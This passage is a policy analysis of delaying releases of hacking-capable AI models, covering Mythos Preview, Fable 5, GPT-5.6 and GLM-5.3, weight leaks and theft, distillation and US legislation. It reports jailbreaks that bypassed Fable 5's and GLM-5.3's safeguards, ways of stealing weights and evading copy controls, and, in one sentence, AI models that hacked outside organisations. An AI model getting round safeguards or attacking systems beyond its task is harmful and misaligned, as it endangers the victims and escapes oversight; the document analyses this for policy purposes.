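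Mythos Preview is a better test of whether distillation helps open models catch up, because Anthropic detected no attempts to distil it. If open models match its hacking ability as quickly as they matched earlier, public models, then access to a model's outputs can't matter very much. If they take much longer, distillation probably did help them before. The test is still flawed, because GPT-5.5, which was open to the public, made a similar jump in the same month, and developers could distil that instead.

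## What happened when models were withheld or leaked

Mythos Preview is one of the few AI models that a developer has held back from the public because of what people might do with it. The best-known earlier case is OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a text for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, but published only a version with 124 million parameters because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5.

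By then, anyone could download a comparable model. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had no access to the full GPT-2, so they followed OpenAI's paper and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and their model did about as well as GPT-2 on several standard tests. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a replication in June, but he decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI.

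Compared with publishing everything in February, OpenAI's staged release delayed free public access to a model of this capability by about six months. Withholding the full model for another eleven weeks added almost nothing, since the Brown model was already out.

OpenAI used the delay to have university researchers study how convincing people found GPT-2's text, how extremists might use the model, and how to detect text it had written. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented misuse, but GPT-2 doesn't seem to have become an important propaganda tool after its full release either, so the danger was probably small from the start.

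### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic had better evidence of danger when it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the developers of both systems had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement.

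Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

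Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The table shows how far repairs of the serious flaws had progressed after six and a half weeks.

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
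| Patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include 175 that were sent unchecked because some maintainers preferred the raw findings. Only 14 percent of all the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone makes a flaw public, and it may have missed some existing patches. But it also says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. It puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, which leaves out the slowest patches if it covers only finished ones.

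Companies that could repair their own code fixed flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. So some of the defensive work didn't depend on Mythos Preview, and a longer head start would have helped most where people were free to check and install repairs.

The choice of defenders also left gaps. Propelex, a vendor writing for security managers, pointed out that central banks, healthcare systems and operators of critical infrastructure were outside the programme. On June 2, eight weeks after the first partners got access, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.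 When the 200 or so partners repair widely used software, they protect everyone who installs the repair, but this does little for a hospital with a badly configured network.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, on June 9, it released Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first widespread release from that tier. Perhaps the safeguards passed their last tests that week. Anthropic says it had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and it came with more safeguards than any earlier Claude model.

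### Which rivals matched it, and when

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. On April 30, Britain's AISI published results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released that month. On the hardest of the institute's short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. No earlier model had completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

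Later tests were more favourable to Mythos Preview. AISI found that a newer version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, because two equally good models with nine successes between them would differ by three or more about 37 percent of the time by chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which GPT-5.5 had failed to do.

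Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, which mostly measure this skill, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. OpenAI caught up here too. On June 26, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the new model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. These are OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI had no general access to Mythos Preview, and the speed suggests that it got there through its own research.

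Open-weight models took longer. GLM-5.2, released on June 16, scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench, and CAISI rated its hacking ability below that of Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 scored about 32 percent when CAISI tested it in July. Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for its next model, GLM-5.3, but the tests may have differed.

Z.ai also withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 when it announced the model on August 14, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Vetted security partners tested it for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai published the weights on August 28. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3* that, by Z.ai's figures, the model was slightly better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, scoring 84.5 percent on one test against their 83.8 and 83.6, but worse than both at exploiting them.

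The two weeks don't seem to have produced strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. The researchers consider GLM-5.3 one of the models Anthropic had been warning about, because it can build complete attacks on its own. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

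GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but probably less reliably. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in Irregular's October tests.

Defenders therefore had a few weeks before a rival company had a similar model, and almost five months before anyone could download a roughly similar one. If we count from February 24, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, the longer period was six months. In June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight one was released less than three months later.

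Anthropic detected no attempt to distil Mythos Preview, yet open-weight models followed after about the usual lag, so rivals evidently didn't need to train on its answers to get close. They could, however, learn from other models. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking solutions from another US company's model, and withholding Mythos Preview could not have prevented that.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

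On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5 for everyone, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut out all users. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

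The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking ability. In Anthropic's much milder account, the method made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

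If that is right, the examples in the report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But repeating those examples with weaker models doesn't show how well Fable 5 would have done on harder targets with the same method, and outsiders can't check this without the report.

Anthropic used the 19 days to train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do. A reviewer using that criterion has to consider which rival models are available, and would rate the same jailbreak as less serious once a good copy of the model exists.

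No open-weight model matched Fable 5 at hacking during the withdrawal. The withdrawal interrupted copying, but anyone who had saved Fable 5's answers in the first three days could keep them. The dates cast some doubt on the claim that Moonshot relied heavily on Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Before K3's release on July 16, the public had access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, three before the withdrawal and fifteen after it ended. If Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable data, as US agencies allege, it must have collected the data and trained on it in that time or had some other source. Those 18 days could fit a last round of training but not most of K3's development.

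### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The US government got involved earlier with GPT-5.6 than with Fable 5. OpenAI had been showing it the model for about a month before launching a limited preview on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Around 20 companies got access. Axios writes that the government had approved them, while OpenAI says only that it had shared their names with the government. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI scheduled the public release for July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

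The administration reportedly wanted US intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model (TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). Neither the agencies nor OpenAI seems to have published what they learned. OpenAI said it would use the preview to keep testing the safeguards, including whether they hindered honest users. In OpenAI's own tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

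OpenAI agreed to the preview but objected to making it a habit, because it "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. That is a real drawback, and the benefit here was limited. Holding back GPT-5.6 could keep one more strong model from attackers for two weeks, but it couldn't delay the capability itself, because Anthropic already had models with similar hacking skills and GPT-5.5, which had come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, was already public.

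### Leaked weights

The restrictions on GPT-2, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 worked in the sense that the developer decided when to end them. Meta lost that choice with LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters that it announced on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later, on March 3, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and anyone could then download them.

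LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests, though stronger models existed at the time. Within days of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. The leak mainly let people run such a model privately and retrain it as they liked, since they could already use comparable models through OpenAI's API. Meta had some copies taken down, with little effect. In July it published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

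A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way. On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. He said the model's main training had finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023, about four months before the leak. Mistral didn't insist on having the file removed, and it released a stronger model the next month.

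The Mistral leak came through a trusted recipient, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. A group also gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. Propelex identifies the group as users of the chat service Discord. They could only send requests to a model running on somebody else's computers, so Anthropic could cut them off once it knew, whereas Meta and Mistral could not recall the files that had leaked. Reviewers can still cut off outside testers if they let them use a model on the developer's servers without sending them the weights.

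### Why stolen weights are worse than copied answers

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model at once, including skills that a person copying it through its outputs would not think to ask about. The thief still needs suitable hardware, which can be a serious obstacle. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much more someone gets by stealing a model's weights than by distilling it. Someone who distils Fable 5 learns from answers that have passed through its filters, as Z.ai found when it tried to collect hacking solutions. Stealing the weights gives a thief the underlying model, which Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, without those filters.

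Thieves can also steal a model before its release, including unfinished versions during training. If a review delays release by three months, thieves have those three months to steal the weights too. The delay therefore prevents others from getting the model only if the company can keep it secure, though this is not a reason to release sooner.

The file's size gives the developer some protection. Copying two terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying takes more than 18 days, so the developer has much more time to notice.

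### How well developers protect weights

RAND, a US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues in 2024. The report describes 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware. It also sets out five levels of security for weights, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
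|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 professionals, several years, up to $1 billion |

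RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights in a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and let staff use a model without being able to download it. It concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4, which gives some idea of how well a leading developer protected its models at the time. It limited outgoing traffic from the systems that hold the weights and required a second person's approval for some kinds of access. The measures aimed to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers. Anthropic explicitly excluded states and the most sophisticated insiders. On RAND's scale, that is around SL3 for outsiders and somewhat lower for insiders. This description is the company's own and is a year and a half old. Its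 defences have probably improved since, but attackers now have much better AI models to help them.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies don't always disclose break-ins. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum, apparently without reaching the models, and the public learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres over about a year. A state that had stolen weights would also have good reason to keep quiet and use them for its own operations.

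### How much these cases can show

This section covers only seven cases, all well known because something unusual happened. Most of CAISI's evaluations led to no public dispute. If some led developers to fix problems privately, review works better than the famous cases suggest. Successful thefts may also be missing from the record, which would make review look better than it is.

The 2026 cases also influenced one another, so they can hardly be treated as separate tests of what a delay does. Four of the models came out within five months, from a few companies competing with one another, and the government's action against Fable 5 probably affected how OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

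The biggest unknown is what would have happened without the delays. We don't know how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws attackers would have found and used by August if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April. Researchers could partly find out by comparing successful attacks on the first 50 or so partners with those on the 150 that joined in June, for the eight weeks when only the first group had access. The groups differ in many ways, so the comparison would be rough, and most victims would have to agree to share their records.

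The table's third column lists the first authorised users outside the company. In the fourth column, the dates for LLaMA and Mistral's model are the dates the models leaked.

| Model | Finished or announced | First outside users | Public access | Rival and route | Use of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Announced February 14, 2019 | Selected researchers | Full model November 5, 2019 | Brown University model, August 22, 2019; independent work | Studies of misuse and detection |
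| LLaMA | Announced February 24, 2023 | Approved researchers | March 3, 2023 | Comparable models already available through OpenAI's API; earlier independent work | Research; one week was too short for much else |
| Mistral's "miqu" | Main training finished September 2023 | Early customers | January 28, 2024 | Stronger closed models already existed; independent work | Commercial use |
| Mythos Preview | In internal use February 24, 2026; announced April 7 | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | No general release planned; Fable 5, of the same class, June 9 | GPT-5.5 close in April, GPT-5.6 Sol level on one test in June, probably independent; GLM-5.3 roughly similar in August, own training and alleged distillation of other models | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by May 22; slow repairs in open-source software |
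| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Released June 9, 2026; withdrawn June 12 | Everyone (Fable 5); selected partners (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 restored July 1 | No open-weight match at hacking during the withdrawal | New filter; draft scale for jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6 | Shown to the government from about late May 2026; announced June 26 | About 20 companies | Scheduled for July 9 | Anthropic already had similar hacking skills; independent work | Government checks, with no published findings; further tests of safeguards |
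| GLM-5.3 | Announced August 14, 2026 | Vetted security partners | Weights published August 28 | Stronger closed US models already existed; independent work | Safety tests; safeguards remained easy to bypass |

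## Policies against copying and changes to the review

The delay gained from a review depends on how long copying takes and how soon rivals would catch up by themselves. Governments can try to lengthen both times, or change when reviewers see a model and who else gets early access. The United States tried both kinds of measure in 2026. Most of these measures are too new to have a measurable effect, and the largest copying campaigns that Anthropic has described took place after the White House publicly condemned the practice.

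### Warnings and sanctions against copiers

In a White House memorandum issued on April 23, 2026, called NSTM-4, science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of extracting capabilities from US models (PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026)). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memo's claim that the copiers used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The memo commits the government to telling US developers who is copying them and how, helping them coordinate, and working with them on best practices. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* points out that the memo's only commitment on penalties is to "explore a range of measures". The next day, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments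 about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

Warnings alone seem to have had little effect. All three companies appear again in Anthropic's September report, which lists far more exchanges for DeepSeek than in February. Copying might have grown faster without the memo, but nothing in the report suggests that it slowed.

Congress has considered stronger measures. The main bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Washington think tank IAPS. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it to buy time for safe development. If it doesn't pass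 before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill requires the government to determine, within 180 days of enactment, which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed US models and which ones sell access to accounts that get around location limits. The government publishes the names of the attackers. Within 210 days, a committee of officials votes on whether to add certain attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that US companies can't supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. The bill also lets the president freeze the property of any entity the government identifies.

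If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the assessment would be due on June 30 and the vote on July 30. Open-weight models usually need about half a year to match a leading model, so a company could copy a model released in January and publish the result before the vote on a penalty. As introduced, the bill also requires a vote only on attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete. The campaigns of 2026 therefore wouldn't force a vote, although the government already has the power to list the companies behind them.

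*From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends leaving the sanctions optional because a president could then offer to withhold a penalty if a company stops copying, which an automatic penalty would not allow. This argument depends on the threat being credible, and the article concedes that past US responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have been disappointing.

### What the bill counts as an attack

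The bill defines an extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The copier must also have got around access controls or location limits, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms of service that specifically forbid training other models on the closed model's answers. Officials may infer this purpose from circumstances, such as a large number of requests about one skill, coordinated accounts, or requests that coincide with the development of another model.

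The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the idea of such a bill but calls this definition too broad, because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them. If the terms forbid training on a model's answers, a foreign start-up that openly pays for an API and trains a small model on them could count as an attacker, just like a company with thousands of fake accounts.

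In other respects, the definition may be too narrow. It covers only foreign entities, so it wouldn't apply if one US company distilled another's model, as Elon Musk has partly admitted xAI did. It also refers to "such querying", which suggests that somebody has to send requests to the model. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on conversations bought from data vendors, and a buyer like that may never have sent Claude a request. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct copying may be fairly simple to stop but that purchases of other people's conversations are much harder to stop. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the House select committee on China, found that some US firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

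### The Entity List and the case of Zhipu

As of October 2026, the US government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List because of distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the list for other reasons, but this did not stop it from collecting Claude's reasoning in June and July 2026 and publishing GLM-5.3 in August. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a US developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier.

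Zhipu's case shows that listing a company doesn't always prevent copying or rapid progress. One case can't show how effective the list is, though, because Zhipu might have done even better with unrestricted access to US chips. The committee goes too far in concluding that nobody can assume Chinese models are still six months behind in areas such as hacking. Five months is close to the usual lag, and Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 was slightly longer.

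It is also unclear whether adding a company to the Entity List would make it illegal to sell that company access to a model. The list controls exports, and a customer who sends requests to a computer in Virginia never receives the weights. The Commerce Department treated such access as an export when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes an export licence requirement whose legal basis people were still debating. The question matters less for Claude because Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies, and those that get access do so under other names.

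Freezing a developer's property would go further, affecting payments, hosting and licences, including those of US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Cognition, for example, built its SWE-2 model from Moonshot's Kimi K3. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* therefore recommends exemptions and transition periods, but each exemption reduces the sanction's effect on the copier.

### Customer checks and shared warnings

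A developer could make copying harder by checking who its customers are, but copiers can get access in many ways. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe direct purchases, access through cloud companies, resellers that automatically hide details about the user, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". Some copiers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their staff. If a developer blocks one route, the copier's software switches to another. Strict checks on the developer's own customers would therefore have to extend to every company that resells access.

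A slightly stricter identity check would probably achieve little, judging by Anthropic's February figures. The three companies sent over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. If an identity check made each fraudulent account cost $50 more, the whole campaign would cost an extra $1.2 million, which is small for a company that trains large models. At the same rate of exchanges per account, a copier would need only about 15 accounts to collect the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic treats as the minimum for a successful campaign. Identity checks will slow a serious copier only if they make new accounts hard to get at any price.

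Sharing warnings among developers should be more useful against a copier that moves from one company to the next. If three developers each need three weeks to detect the same group, and it moves on after every ban, it can collect data for nine weeks. If the first developer immediately passes on the group's payment details and network addresses, the group gets little more than three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some of this information, but Bloomberg reported in April that they were holding back because they didn't know what antitrust law allowed competitors to exchange.

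In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, and Congress put a similar protection into law the next year. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* proposes the same two steps for distillation. IAPS notes that H.R. 8283 doesn't deal with the antitrust problem. The bill sets up a confidential channel from developers to the government, but not one between developers.

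A bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Anthropic and OpenAI had already built defences by then, so the guidance would probably help smaller developers most. That could be valuable because copiers look for the least protected model that has the skill they want.

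Even good checks may delay copying by only a few weeks, because training probably takes up most of the time needed to copy a model. That delay is still worth having if the checks are cheap and rarely bother honest customers. No developer seems to have published a measurement of how much identity checks or shared warnings have delayed a copier.

### Chip controls and independent catch-up

Export controls on advanced chips are the main US policy that could slow a Chinese rival's own research. They limit how many models a company can train, how large those models can be, and how much reinforcement learning it can do. Some advocates of rules against distillation worry that copying gets around these limits. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, says the bill closes a loophole that lets China avoid the chip controls by distilling US models instead of training its own.

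The phrase "instead of" is misleading, because a copier still has to train a model. IAPS argues more convincingly that chips let copiers collect more answers and do more with them. It wants the Commerce Department to consider distillation when it decides on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and to look at Chinese companies that rent US chips in other countries. NSTM-4 mentions neither issue. Anthropic also asked for tighter export controls in July, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

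These two arguments can both be right, because distillation can make up for a shortage of chips and still need chips to work. Suppose a rival could buy 100 units of computing power, and the controls cut this to 50. If distillation doubles the results from each unit, the rival gets the results of 100 units, compared with 200 if there were no controls. The controls still halve what the rival can do, even though they appear to have failed, and preventing distillation as well would halve it again.

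The controls may have less effect than that. If the scaling results of Busbridge and colleagues also hold for copying through an API, distillation most helps companies with little computing power, which are the ones the controls affect most. But it can't replace the chips they need for reinforcement learning.

If methods improve at the pace that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, halving a follower's chips would delay it by nine months, if everything else stayed the same. Methods for language models may be improving faster, which would shorten the delay.

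Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips, so a better estimate isn't possible. Some restricted chips also get past the export controls. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to IAPS. The controls affect a whole industry over years, so a government can't use them to respond to one newly finished model. They also don't slow other US developers.

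### The June 2026 executive order

An executive order of June 2 changed the US government's role in pre-release reviews. Under the order, officials design a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that a leaked earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

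Thirty days of government access need not delay a release by 30 days. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it and gave the first outside partners access. A government test could have fitted into those six weeks without delaying anything, and defenders could have been warned a month earlier. If the test instead follows the developer's own work, it adds a delay of one month under the signed order and three under the draft. If copying takes four months and an independent rival would appear in month six, a three-month review would postpone the first rival version by only two months. Shortening the review from three months to one therefore loses less of this delay than the two-month difference suggests, provided that officials can finish their tests in time.

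The order's gaps matter more than the length of its review period. The classified test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never count as covered. The 30 days also lead up to a planned release, so a model that the company keeps for its own use never has to enter the process. Developers may ask whether a model under development is covered, but the order doesn't require them to.

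On paper, the order also doesn't require companies to hand over a finished model, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that this promise soon stopped holding in practice. He points to the restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 later in June, and to an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A company that sees this is unlikely to feel free to refuse the next request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion by late June, calling the order a disguised system of preapproval.

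Conner objects to a president restricting dangerous models in secret, without standards set by law or oversight by the courts. The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could find it harder to test US models before release. Conner wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

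Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the order works. The administration seems not to have published any findings from its review of GPT-5.6 or any figures on the flaws its clearinghouse has helped fix.

### Earlier testing and wider access for defenders

In September 2026 OpenAI offered to let outsiders test its models during training. This would help with dangers that arise before a model is finished, such as accidents inside the company. Hansen notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked outside organisations, so the Hugging Face break-in was not the only one.

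Early testing could give defenders more time without delaying the release. If testers find a dangerous skill eight weeks before training ends, defenders get eight more weeks, however long copying takes. Later training may add skills that the early tests didn't show, so testers would have to repeat the important tests on the final version. They should work on the developer's servers to protect the weights. So far early testing is only an offer, and its value will depend on what testers may examine and whether they may publish their findings.

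Some laws already regulate more of a developer's internal conduct than the executive order does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to test those models, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft.

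None of the three makes a developer wait for government approval, so they add little to the review delay. They can still give officials a warning, and the EU's security requirement directly addresses the theft of weights. But they can also miss copied models. California's law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Distillation saves computation, so a copy could have much the same skills as a covered model and still fall below the threshold. A test of what a model can do would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test many more models. Outsiders also can't judge how well California's rule on internal use works, because the summaries go to the state and not to the public.

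Staged access for defenders has more evidence behind it than any other change to the review, because Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws. The June order is meant to widen such access by directing the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The first round of Mythos access left out these kinds of organisation.

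Every new partner is another possible source of leaks, and a small hospital is easier to hack than Microsoft. Limiting the number of requests would make a stolen login less useful to a copier, but it would also hinder partners, who need many requests to scan a large system for flaws. It may be safer for a security company or a government agency to run the model for small organisations and send them the fixes.

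### Reviewing the followers' models

No US review can cover everything a Chinese developer releases. The November House report cites public accounts of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, in which the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The United States could try to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, but Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to do so. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but not on weights that a developer has already published. Zhou reports that Washington has so far preferred to support American alternatives and ban government purchases of Chinese models. IAPS wants to forbid federal agencies from using any model made by a company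 that copies other models' capabilities. Such a ban could protect an agency from a model with poor security, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using that model.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment before offering its public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. These rules mostly concern the content a model produces, not whether it can attack a network, and they don't prevent developers from publishing weights for the rest of the world. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could cover the dangerous skills of followers' models far better than any American rule. As of December, the standards have only been announced, and it isn't yet known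 whether they will apply to open weights.

US pressure could make Chinese cooperation harder. According to Martindale, China threatened "countermeasures" in September if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would hurt American companies that build on these models, but they would also ease a reviewer's concern about attackers, because fewer people could download the next GLM.

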